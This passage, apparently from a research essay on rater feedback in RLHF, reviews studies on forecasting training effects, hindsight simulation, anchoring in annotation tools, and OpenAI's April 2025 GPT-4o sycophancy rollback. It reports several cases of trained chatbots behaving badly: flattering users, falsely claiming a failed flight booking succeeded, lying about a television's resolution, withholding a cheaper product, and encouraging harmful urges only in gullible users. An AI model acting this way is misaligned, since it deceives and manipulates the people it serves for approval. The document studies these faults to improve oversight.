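The sustainability result shows how easily someone could misread such a preview. Most raters in that dataset placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so indifference to the environment probably doesn't explain the result. After looking at the comparisons, Movva and colleagues concluded that the raters disliked sustainability advice because it was irrelevant to the question. A reward model might still learn to penalise it where it is relevant. "You are teaching the model to avoid sustainability"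 would be a fair warning about that risk but would misdescribe what raters want.

### Forecasts from reading the data

The clearest test of forecasting accuracy comes from a simpler kind of training, in which a model learns to imitate example answers without anyone comparing answers. This training can have surprising effects. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) cites a finding that models trained on insecure computer code became badly misaligned in general.

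Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote over 5,000 questions for *Alignment Forecasting*, each about whether training a particular model on a particular dataset would significantly increase a fault such as deception or sycophancy. They then trained the models and measured each fault with 200 multiple-choice questions.

Leading language models forecast poorly when they only read a sample of the data and gave a probability, with AUCs from 0.48 to 0.65. On a test in which half the faults appeared, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time. Models that forecast how training would affect them did slightly worse than chance.

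Splitting up the problem gave much better results. One language model searched the dataset for corrupting patterns and wrote a report, and a reader model scored how strongly and how broadly the data pushed towards misbehaviour. A logistic regression combined these scores with how often the fault usually appears and how prone the model already was to it. This forecaster reached an AUC of 0.801 on held-out models and datasets.

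The forecaster's probabilities were also well calibrated. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, was 0.134, where lower is better. About 22% of the faults in the test appeared, so answering "22%" every time would score about 0.172, which is worse but not by a huge margin.

Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from real training data. The resulting models gave fewer bad answers to the multiple-choice questions, but the benefit in longer conversations was unclear. Each of their datasets contained 1,000 examples. None contained comparisons, so we don't know how accurate the forecasts would be for ratings. I wouldn't expect them to be more accurate, since a forecast for a comparison must also account for the rejected answer.

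Some effects may be invisible to anyone who reads the data. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, used datasets that change a model's favourite animal, leader or place without mentioning the new favourite. People and language models had screened the examples for visible connections. Neither searching for keywords nor asking GPT-4o to judge the data revealed anything.

The paper's own method averages a model's internal activations over the dataset. It then multiplies this average by a scaling factor and adds it to the activations of the model not yet trained on the dataset while that model answers test questions. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favourite.

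| Favourite | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK are impressive. The forecast for Reagan has the right direction but predicts almost none of the effect, and the one for New York has the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues describe the method as reliable, but the last two rows seem inconsistent with that. They also tried a range of scaling factors and reported the best result. A developer who hadn't yet trained the model wouldn't know which factor was best, so real forecasts would probably be worse.

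These datasets are artificial, and ordinary ratings may rarely have such hidden effects. But if a careful reader can't find the effect in a whole dataset, a rater can't guess it from a pair of answers.

### Who sees the forecasts

At present these forecasts are for developers and researchers. Three machine-learning researchers judged 41 of Movva and colleagues' 47 features helpful, but no raters saw them. Chen and colleagues intend their forecasts for developers who choose training data and outside auditors who check it. *Anatomy of Post-Training* proposes removing an unwanted factor from the training signal, so that the developer can correct the effect without asking raters to do anything. In the toy example, this would mean cancelling the weight on length and keeping the weight on correctness. Such corrections can backfire, as Lamparth and colleagues' penalty on length did.

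Influence scores can be computed fast enough to show to raters. For 100,000 comparisons, Min and colleagues needed 11.1 hours to compute and compress the gradients and then 92 seconds to calculate the influences, or about 0.4 seconds per comparison in total. The two possible choices in a comparison push the weights in opposite directions, so one gradient is enough for both, and a rater could see an estimate for each answer before choosing. A larger reward model would take longer, but a developer could prepare the estimates overnight.

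It is less obvious what to show the rater. The true effect of one rating is tiny. Among 15,000 comparisons, the toy rating's influence of 1.25 would change the loss on the validation pair by only about 0.00008. A rater who saw that number might reasonably conclude that care was pointless. A forecast of a habit's effect would be more useful. If the rater made 500 similar choices, the loss would change by about 0.04, which is worth knowing, and the estimate would depend less on the quirks of one pair.

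Showing raters a single score for "helpful" or "harmful" would be risky even if the score were accurate. Raters would probably follow it, as people followed the numbers in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' first experiment. Their ratings would move closer to the answers in the validation set, so the developer would be paying many people to repeat the judgement of a few.

A description of the effect leaves more of the judgement to the rater. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) has a language model read a dataset and predict changes in behaviour that are specific enough to test. For the toy rater, such a prediction might be "the model will write longer answers, including when it is wrong". The rater could reply that length had nothing to do with the choice, which no forecast can reveal.

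Raters seem able to explain their preferences, at least roughly. Some raters in the Community Alignment dataset explained in writing why they preferred an answer, and Movva and colleagues compared 5,000 of these explanations with the features their tool had found in the same pairs of answers. About 60% of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's features, against 33% for features picked at random from those the pair lacked. People's stated reasons aren't always their real ones, but a developer who asked raters directly about length would at least learn which effects they had intended.

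## Tools that show consequences while people rate

Forecasts of what training will do mostly go to developers, but a few tools already show people some consequence of a judgement before they commit to it. For example, a tool might show what happens to a customer who follows a chatbot's advice, or which answers a scoring rule would reward. None of the tools shows how a model's weights would change, which is harder to work out.

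### What happens after the answer

A rater comparing two answers about which television to buy usually has to guess how each purchase would turn out from what the answers claim. If a chatbot falsely says that a cheap television has the resolution the customer needs, a rater who can't check will expect a happy customer and rate the answer highly. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that training on such ratings teaches a model to raise expectations, because that earns good ratings however the purchase turns out.

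In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, the evaluator rates a chatbot only after seeing both a conversation and its simulated outcome. A simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy. A language model acting as a "world model" then simulates what the customer discovers, for example that the television lacks the required resolution.

In one example, the customer needs 8K resolution at the lowest price. Only the chatbot can see the details of the three televisions on offer. The last column gives what the researchers call true utility, which is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something that doesn't meet the requirement. For a suitable purchase, it is the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid.

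| Television | Price | Resolution | True utility if bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,860 | 8K | 0.77 |
| B | $1,010 | Not specified | −1 if it lacks 8K |
| C | $1,438 | 8K | 1 |

A chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that B had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it. A chatbot trained with hindsight recommended C.

The chatbot must not be able to influence the simulated outcome. Liang and colleagues suggest keeping the conversation out of the world model's prompt, so that a persuasive lie about a television can't make it perform better in the simulation. They argue that the chatbot then has no reason to mislead the customer, even if the world model is inaccurate. But a chatbot could still learn to exploit the inaccuracies. If the world model wrongly predicts that a useless supplement cures insomnia, evaluators will reward the chatbot for recommending it.

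A simulation can also stop too early. Liang and colleagues prove that whatever happens after N simulated steps can change the difference in value between two conversations by at most:

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, the limit is 9 points if the simulation stops immediately and about 1.1 points if it runs for 20 steps. Short simulations are therefore riskier for advice whose harms appear late, such as advice about a pension.

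During training, a language model played both the customer and the evaluator, and supplied 10,000 comparisons for each kind of advice. A small Llama model trained with PPO on immediate ratings had an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its average true utility was −0.71, so its simulated customers would have done better to buy nothing. Training on hindsight ratings instead lowered satisfaction to 0.41 but raised true utility to 0.18. True utility was still 0.12 when the outcomes were simulated by the chatbot's own model, which was weaker.

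Liang and colleagues checked whether the simulated evaluator resembled people by having 30 people judge each of ten scenarios. The majority agreed with the language model every time. With only ten scenarios, though, that result would occur about one time in 20 even if the true rate of agreement were 74%. The participants chose between two shops after talking to the chatbots, apparently without learning how their purchases turned out, so the check doesn't establish that the model's judgments match those of people who know the outcome.

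### How people's ratings changed

Liang and colleagues also tested two trained chatbots on 200 people from Prolific, half using each. Each person had to find a product that met a given requirement and could ask about the required feature and the price. They then decided whether to buy and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. The researchers then told buyers whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again. Buyers also chose whether to keep or return the product.

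| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First satisfaction rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second satisfaction rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The second ratings clearly showed which chatbot served people better, but a developer could not have told this from the first ratings. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, people's first ratings did not correlate significantly with true utility (p = 0.47).

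This is good evidence that learning about an outcome can improve ratings, at least when the researchers know the right answer and can check ratings against it. But the participants learned facts about the products instead of seeing simulated outcomes, which could be less accurate and which people might trust less. Also, nobody trained a model on the participants' second ratings.

The study also had no group that received the facts before the first rating. Raters told at the start which televisions had 8K resolution would presumably have penalised the lie without seeing a disappointed customer. Fact-checking may therefore be enough where the facts are available. Simulated outcomes would be most useful for questions whose answers nobody can look up, such as how to end a quarrel with a sibling, but developers would find those simulations hard to verify too.

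An accurate account of the outcome can still leave out something important. In another example, the customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned one for $950 but not another for $770, and the customer bought the $950 one. An evaluator who learned only that this dishwasher had adjustable racks would have no reason to object. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of hindsight may still encourage a chatbot to withhold information. Showing the evaluator the details of every product would solve the problem in this small shop, but no one can list everything a chatbot might have left out of a medical answer.

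Seeing the outcome also doesn't tell evaluators how training will change the model. The researchers trained their chatbots only on shopping conversations, but the training affected other abilities. On a test of spotting made-up answers, their accuracy fell from 57% to 50% after training on immediate ratings and rose to 58% after training with hindsight. An evaluator who saw a customer return a television would learn why the chatbot's answer was bad, but not that rewarding such answers could make the model worse at judging facts elsewhere.

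### Which answers a rule would credit

The effect of a scoring rule is easier to show than the effect of training, because a program can apply the rule immediately. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) describes a prototype for experts who write such rules. The expert lists "nuggets", individual pieces of information that an answer must contain, should contain or should avoid. A language model then looks for each nugget in every answer.

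In Dietz's example, an expert reading reports about the avocado trade highlights a sentence about criminal groups in Mexico and adds a short note. A language model turns this into a question about how demand for avocados has contributed to crime there. Before saving this question as a nugget, the expert can press "Check Impact" to see how many reports match it. For each match, the tool shows a supporting quotation and a grade from 1 (only on the same topic) to 5 (fully covered). It also shows whether the model recognises the highlighted sentence. The expert can then reword the question and check again.

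The display can reveal when a question is worded too generally or too specifically to affect the ranking. A question that all ten reports match equally well adds the same amount to every score, and a question that none match adds nothing. Once the expert has written several nuggets, another screen shows the ranking of systems based on all of them and the effect of each one alone.

Check Impact comes close to previewing a rating's effects, since it shows the expert what a decision would change while they can still revise it. But it covers only existing answers. If a developer used the nugget scores as rewards, the expert would know which current reports got points, but not how a model would learn to get them. For example, the model might learn to add the same sentence about avocado crime to every report on Mexican farming.

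Dietz reports no user study, so it is unknown whether Check Impact helps experts write better nuggets, or how much of any improvement would come from that feature rather than the rest of the tool.

The feature could make some rules worse. A nugget that matches no reports may be badly worded, or it may identify something important that every system left out. An expert who assumes the wording is bad might change or delete a useful nugget. Experts in this workflow also get their ideas by reading existing reports. Dietz recommends randomizing the order and hiding system names to reduce bias, but these steps don't help an expert think of something that none of the reports mention.

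### A proposed change to a prompt

*CALICO* (Yuan, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for researchers who use a language model to label large collections of text. The researcher starts with a codebook, which defines the labels, and CALICO turns it into a prompt. After reading some of the resulting labels, the researcher describes in ordinary language what the model got wrong. CALICO proposes a revised prompt with the changes marked, and saves it only if the researcher approves.

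Before approving, the researcher sees how the instructions would change, but has to run the prompt to find out which labels the new instructions would change.

The large improvements that Yuan and colleagues report came from an automatic optimiser, not from the preview. Two experts had labelled conversations with AI companions by how much users disclosed about themselves. The optimiser revised the prompts using those labels, and average agreement on new messages rose by 13.0 percentage points with one expert and 7.4 with the other. Nobody had to read or approve the revisions during this test. Yuan and colleagues state that they didn't run a live user study.

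The results suggest that reading a revised prompt isn't enough to judge it. For the first expert, the optimiser raised accuracy in judging whether a disclosure was a confession from 52.6% to 82.0%, but accuracy on the depth of disclosure went from 61.0% to 58.7%, a drop small enough to be chance. A person comparing the old and new instructions might have found both revisions equally sensible. When labelled examples are available, CALICO can check a revision more directly by testing it on some of them and undoing it if accuracy falls too far.

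Any such test also depends on whose labels count as correct, just as influence functions depend on the developer's validation set. The two experts gave the same label for intimacy only 34.8% of the time. A prompt tuned to the first expert's labels agreed with that expert on 75.2% of new messages but with the second on 41.0%. If the tool displayed "accuracy will improve", that could therefore be true for one expert and false for the other.

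### Feedback on mistakes

Telling annotators what they did wrong is simpler than telling them what their work will change. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) followed two groups of annotators at IBM for about a year. The annotators wrote questions for a chatbot that answers from a collection of documents, corrected its answers and marked which passages were relevant. The researchers wanted difficult conversations for testing language models, so they treated frequent corrections and varied passages as signs of quality.

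Seven internal annotators could message the researchers directly and met them on video calls. Forty external annotators worked for another company and communicated with the researchers only through an intermediary. Both groups began with a pilot, in which the conversations were too easy. The researchers then gave both groups feedback and new examples, and added automatic hints and a checklist to the tool.

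| | External, pilot | Internal, pilot | External, afterwards | Internal, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions per conversation | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 7.6 |
| Answers corrected per conversation | 1.1 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| Share of answers corrected | 28% | 41% | 71% | 92% |
| Different relevant passages per question | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.3 |

The last two rows, calculated from the published averages, help compare the groups. Internal annotators corrected more than twice as many answers per conversation as external annotators, partly because the internal conversations were longer. Reviewers later accepted 87% of the internal conversations and 69% of the external ones.

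Rosenthal and colleagues attribute the internal group's better work to closer contact, but other differences between the groups could also explain it. The company paid internal annotators by the hour and external ones per accepted conversation, which rewards speed. Five of the seven internal annotators had at least five years' experience, while 16 of the 24 external annotators who answered a survey had less than three. Internal annotators also reviewed both groups' conversations, and may have preferred their own group's. The other company had rejected 309 of 800 external conversations before this review, so the 69% figure covers only those that passed the first check. The researchers discuss the effects of pay and reviewers' possible bias, and acknowledge that this was not a controlled experiment.

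Both internal and external annotators improved after the pilot, but the researchers had changed the instructions, examples and tool together, so the improvement can't be credited to the hints. In a survey, annotators rated how much quality would suffer without the hints, on a scale from 1 to 5. Internal annotators gave an average of 4.29 and external annotators 2.88. If hints mainly made up for a lack of direct contact with the researchers, the external group should have valued them more. Perhaps people needed conversations with the researchers to understand why the hints mattered.

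The automatic comments used in the review were a weak guide to quality. For instance, they flagged a conversation with four questions if it had fewer than six different relevant passages. Of the external conversations, 74% of those that reviewers rejected had at least one automatic comment, as did 60% of those they accepted. Given the acceptance rate, reviewers rejected about 36% of conversations with a comment and 23% of those without one. The 60% figure is high partly because reviewers could repair a flagged conversation. Annotators could also reach the six-passage minimum by marking doubtful passages as relevant, much as Tetris trainers could shrink the uncertainty bars by pressing either key.

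None of this information concerned the effect of the annotators' work on a model.

### Seeing the model's judgement first

Any tool that shows raters a model's behaviour can influence how they correct it. Psychologists call this anchoring, a pull towards the first answer a person sees.

Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, studied a model that learned while people labelled data for it. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk read facts about a person, such as age, education and occupation, and judged whether that person earned more than $80,000 a year. The researchers randomly assigned the workers to three groups. The first saw only the facts, the second also saw the model's prediction, and the third saw both, plus a bar chart of the five facts that had influenced the prediction most. The model retrained after every label. Each worker labelled 20 cases for an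 early-stage model, which started at 50% to 55% accuracy, and 20 for a late-stage model.

Ghai and colleagues found that explanations helped people match their trust to the model's quality and give richer feedback. But the explanations also anchored people's judgements to the model's and took more mental effort. People's responses depended on their knowledge of the task, their experience with AI and how much they enjoy thinking hard.

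Anchoring is particularly unhelpful here, because people are labeling the cases where the model is least certain. Suppose workers are right 70% of the time on their own, and the model is right 50% of the time on these cases. If workers copy the model on three cases in ten, their accuracy falls to 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.64. With a model that was right 90% of the time, the same copying would raise it to 0.76. Ghai and colleagues cite an earlier questionnaire by Stephanie Rosenthal and Anind Dey in which showing a system's prediction, along with other context, did improve labels. But even a correct copied label has limited value for training, because it mostly repeats the model's own prediction.

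*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a newer, preregistered experiment with 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations. People labelled the themes in excerpts from community discussions, for example about vaccine decisions in New York. Some worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by a language model, either as text, as text that named AI as the source, or as highlighted choices.

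The suggestions significantly shifted people's labels towards the model's. They didn't save time. On the New York excerpts, annotators took 54 seconds per excerpt without help and between 66 and 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions, though those with suggestions also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. People with suggestions felt more confident and believed they understood the community better. They failed simple checks of understanding about as often as everyone else, so they hadn't just stopped reading.

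Labels made with the suggestions were no longer an independent check on the model. When Schroeder and colleagues used them to measure the accuracy of language models, the models scored significantly higher than against labels from people working unaided. The suggestions may not have made the labels worse, since several labels can reasonably fit the same excerpt, and a suggestion may remind someone of a theme they overlooked.

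Pooling several people's answers can make this worse. Schroeder and colleagues counted a label as correct if at least three of five annotators chose it. Suppose each annotator has a 40% chance of choosing a label unaided and a 60% chance after seeing it suggested. The chance that a majority chooses it rises from 32% to 68%, a much larger increase than the 20 points for each annotator.

How dangerous a preview is depends on what it contains. Showing raters the reward model's preferred answer would be close to what Schroeder and colleagues did. Telling the rater that a customer's television lacks 8K resolution provides a fact to weigh. A forecast that a choice will make answers longer falls somewhere between the two, especially if it appears as a red warning.

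### Asking for a first judgement

A developer can limit anchoring by recording a rater's choice before showing the preview, then letting the rater revise that choice. Dietz's tool similarly requires the expert to highlight a passage or write a note before the language model offers any help. In the shopping study, Liang and colleagues collected ratings before and after people learned the outcome.

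Those shoppers were willing to change their minds. Among people who used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, the average fell by more than a point. But they had learned something clear and relevant about a product they had chosen. A rater who learns that a choice might make future answers slightly longer has much less reason to revise it, and may stick with it just to be consistent.

Keeping both the first and revised choices also lets the developer see what the preview changed. For example, raters might revise 80 of 1,000 comparisons, with 75 of those revisions favouring the shorter answer. The developer could then train one reward model on the first choices and another on the revised ones, and compare the two models. This test would be unfair if raters who expected a preview put less thought into their first choice. If the developer showed previews for only a random half of the comparisons,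 without telling raters in advance which ones, raters would have a reason to take every first choice seriously.

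## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and users' thumbs-up ratings

Comparing two trained models shows a developer the effect of ratings only if the developer tests for the right thing. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, after training it partly on ratings from ordinary users. OpenAI could question the finished model for as long as it liked, while a preview would give a rater far less access. It released the update anyway and withdrew it within days because the model flattered people.

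### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. The shorter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out on 29 April, according to a post with the same title on the company's forum (2025). The longer, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May.

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer with several reward signals, such as whether it is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weights OpenAI gives these signals shape the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI adjusted the model's default personality to make it feel more intuitive. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

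OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". It says that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable answers and "likely" amplified the shift. Users' stored memories made the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that they do so broadly. In its earlier account, OpenAI put more of the blame on ratings, saying that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It did not estimate in either account how much the thumbs data contributed, and it called its explanation an early assessment. To measure the contribution, OpenAI would have had to train the same update without the thumbs signal and compare the two models.

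Changes that each look harmless can add up. As a made-up example, suppose the old rewards score a frank answer one point above a flattering one, and each of three changes raises the flattering answer's score by 0.4 points. The frank answer still scores 0.6 points higher after any one change, but 0.2 points lower after all three, so training starts to favour flattery. A preview of the thumbs signal alone would not have shown this either.

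OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

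### The missing measurement

Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. A small number of users tried the new model in an A/B test and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI decided that the users' reaction outweighed the testers' unease.

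None of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. The A/B test was a poor substitute because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter them and then do well in a test that counts such ratings, so the test can't reveal a fault in the ratings themselves.

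By 2023, researchers had published several sycophancy tests, which change what the user seems to want and check whether the answer changes too. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked five AI assistants to comment on poems, arguments and mathematical solutions, then repeated the requests with remarks such as "I really like the poem" or "I did not write the poem". The assistants praised the same text more when users said they liked it or had written it. In another test, the researchers replied to answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

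A test like this would probably have caught a model that flattered people as broadly as the April update did. OpenAI said afterwards that it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process and that it should have paid closer attention to the expert testers. The lesson about testers is easier to draw in hindsight, and OpenAI doesn't say how often they had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out fine.

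### What users think the buttons do

Users who rated responses had even less information than OpenAI about how their ratings would affect the model. Paid raters at least know they are hired to rate, whereas a user who presses thumbs-up may only want to say thank you.

*Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026), a study done with the online marketplace eBay, inspected 40 products with generative AI features, 32 of which collected feedback. Most of those examined gave no indication of what happens to the feedback. A user couldn't tell, for example, whether a vote would change the model for everyone or only adjust their own recommendations. Any explanation usually appeared after the user had pressed thumbs up or down, and in some cases the product had already sent the vote.

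The researchers also interviewed 13 eBay users as they tried a prototype feedback form. Participants disagreed about whether the thumbs rated the text they had just received or the whole feature. The difference matters for training, since someone who finds an AI assistant intrusive may give a thumbs-down to a good answer.

Some participants immediately recognised that feedback could help fine-tune a model. Others thought feedback was valuable but doubted that anyone would read it or fix the problem. All participants found the prototype's privacy notice generally clear, though some said they would be unlikely to read it in real life. These interviews show that users can misunderstand the buttons, but with only 13 participants, all customers of one company, they can't show how many users do.

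Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) report a larger survey, of 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, in *Constraining Participation*. About 76% had used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and 29% had written comments. Among those who wrote comments, the most common main motive was to contribute to AI development, so many of them evidently believed that feedback improves the system. They were right. Cooper and Zafiroglu note that OpenAI had used feedback on false answers from ChatGPT, along with other data, to make GPT-4 less prone to inventing facts. But they designed the survey to find out who gives feedback, how and why, so it can't show whether users knew that approving one agreeable answer might make the model more agreeable to everyone.

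The respondents were also unusually well informed, as over a fifth worked or had worked in AI or a related field. Even so, among the 78 who hadn't given feedback through ChatGPT, the most common reason was that they didn't know they could.

### Whether people reward flattery

If raters prefer agreement, training on their ratings could make a model sycophantic without anyone intending it. Sharma and colleagues looked for this preference in 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They had GPT-4 label each pair of answers on 23 features and estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters chose. But the largest effect of any single feature was only about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

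They then had crowdworkers without internet access compare two answers to each of 266 common misconceptions, one that convincingly agreed with the misconception and one that corrected it and explained why it was wrong. The workers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. They didn't hold the misconceptions, and a user who did might find the agreeable answer more attractive.

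The reward model used to train Claude 2, another Anthropic model, had the same weakness. For the hardest misconceptions, it scored the agreeable answer higher than the explained correction 45% of the time. When the correction came without an explanation, it scored the agreeable answer higher for 95% of all the misconceptions. Yet selecting answers with this reward model reduced some kinds of sycophancy, and reinforcement learning increased some kinds and reduced others. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so ratings can't be the only cause.

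A model should agree with a user who is right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore separated agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones. For three public datasets, they used a language model to judge whether users' claims were valid and how far each answer agreed with them. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one.

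| Dataset | Raters | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | Crowdworkers imagining they had made the request | +10.6 | +3.4 | +12.5 | +2.9 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to the website | +8.6 | +23.4 | +7.8 | +16.3 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 | +1.0 | +1.8 |

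Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. This is evidence against the view that people generally teach models to flatter them. The Chatbot Arena row is less reassuring. Its raters most resemble ChatGPT users, because they judge answers to their own questions, and they rewarded agreement more when the stakes were high and when their moral claims were wrong. The datasets also contain different questions and answers, so the difference between the rows may not be due to the raters alone.

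### How a slight preference grows

Training a model on even a weak preference can have a large effect. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when this happens, starting from the same formula for the ideal trained model that Rafailov and colleagues use.

Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim 20% of the time, and raters choose the agreeing answer 52.5% of the time, barely more than half. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this corresponds to a lead of 0.1 points. If β is 0.1, as in the toy example, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(0.1 / 0.1), or about 2.7:

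new rate of agreement = 0.2 × 2.7 / (0.2 × 2.7 + 0.8) ≈ 40%

The rate of false agreement doubles, even though the preference is too slight for any individual rater to notice in their own choices. If the original model agreed with the claim only 1% of the time, the same training would raise the rate to just under 3%. Shapira and colleagues point out that when a model is so confident that the user's opinion doesn't affect its answer, training has little agreement to amplify.

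The example assumes that all agreeing answers get the same score. When scores vary, strong training can increase sycophancy even if corrections score higher on average, because a few flattering answers get very high scores. The researchers found that reward gaps favouring agreement were common in their experiments. They suggest penalising agreement by the smallest amount that stops sycophancy from increasing.

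### Training on simulated thumbs

Months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models. In one setting in their paper, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the chatbot tried to book a flight and received an error message that the user couldn't see. The simulated users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

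Even someone who understood training perfectly could reward this lie. They would need to learn the outcome, like the shoppers in Liang and colleagues' study, rather than how the model's weights would change.

In another setting, Williams and colleagues had simulated users ask a chatbot therapist about harmful urges, such as taking drugs. They made 2% of the users gullible and ready to reward encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage those users' urges while giving the other 98% sensible advice. An average rating could easily hide this behaviour.

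Obvious remedies didn't reliably work. Mixing safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total, did little to stop the chatbot from encouraging harmful urges. When the researchers used another model to filter out harmful conversations, the booking chatbot stopped lying about tickets but learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by mentioning the weather in New York.

The researchers also ran sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues. The chatbots often scored about the same as before training, and there was no difference when only 2% of users were gullible. So the test that OpenAI lacked might catch general flattery but miss a model that manipulates a few people. To detect the manipulation, a developer would have to inspect conversations like those the model was trained on.

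All the users were simulated, and they rewarded harmful answers more readily than most people would. But *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that real users of Anthropic's Claude.ai gave thumbs-up at above-average rates to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them. Such conversations were a small share of the total. These users might have rated the answers lower if asked later, or they may have a lasting wish to let someone else decide.

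Ratings aren't necessary to produce this kind of fault. According to *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), training models to sound warmer raised their error rate by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions, and by 11.0 when the user stated a belief. The April update also changed GPT-4o's personality, which could have caused some of its flattery. Memory could also have contributed. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by about seven points.

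### Changes since the rollback

In its first account of the update, OpenAI said it was revising how it collects and uses feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. By May it had also committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even when A/B tests look good, and planned to let volunteers try some models early. It didn't promise to stop using thumbs-up ratings.

These were intentions, and little public evidence shows how OpenAI now weights user feedback. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of sycophancy in 106 models, cites a document that covers both the rollback and a training reward meant to reduce sycophancy. If OpenAI has added such a reward, it is correcting for users' preference for sycophancy, much as other developers correct for length, instead of expecting users to rate differently.

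Measuring long-term satisfaction would require asking people about an answer later, perhaps a week after they followed its advice. Their ratings would help identify bad advice whose effects they had noticed, but would be less useful for identifying flattery they still enjoyed. The few people who replied might also not be typical of users.

Explaining the buttons better would be easier, but the wording matters. Frik and colleagues recommend explaining how a company uses feedback and emphasising benefits to the user, such as more customised recommendations, rather than vague "model improvements". This may well persuade more people to respond. But if the company uses the votes to train a model for everyone, users who expect customised recommendations have good reason to reward whatever pleases them personally. A label such as "Should ChatGPT answer other people this way?" would describe that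 use more accurately. Some users would still press thumbs-up for flattery, but they would be answering the question the developer needs answered.

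## When raters who know more have reason to exaggerate

Telling users that their votes will train the model for everyone could make them vote more thoughtfully, but it could also make them vote strategically, giving ratings that differ from their own judgement in order to influence the trained model. For example, a user who finds ChatGPT slightly too cautious might give a thumbs-down to every answer with a warning in it, even when they found the warning useful.

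Telling raters how training works could make their ratings less useful, because they want different things from a model. The developer pools their ratings to train a single model, so few raters get exactly what they want. A rater who knows how the pooling works can sometimes bring the model closer to their own preferences by giving a false rating. If enough raters do this, the developer ends up with worse data than if it had told them nothing.

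*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes annotators as "strategic agents once they understand the aggregation rule". But understanding the rule only gives raters a way to misreport. To have a reason to, they must also care about the result. Some people do, as shown by the players who gave up money to train a fairer AI, though they did this by turning down bad offers, which isn't lying.

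### Averages and medians

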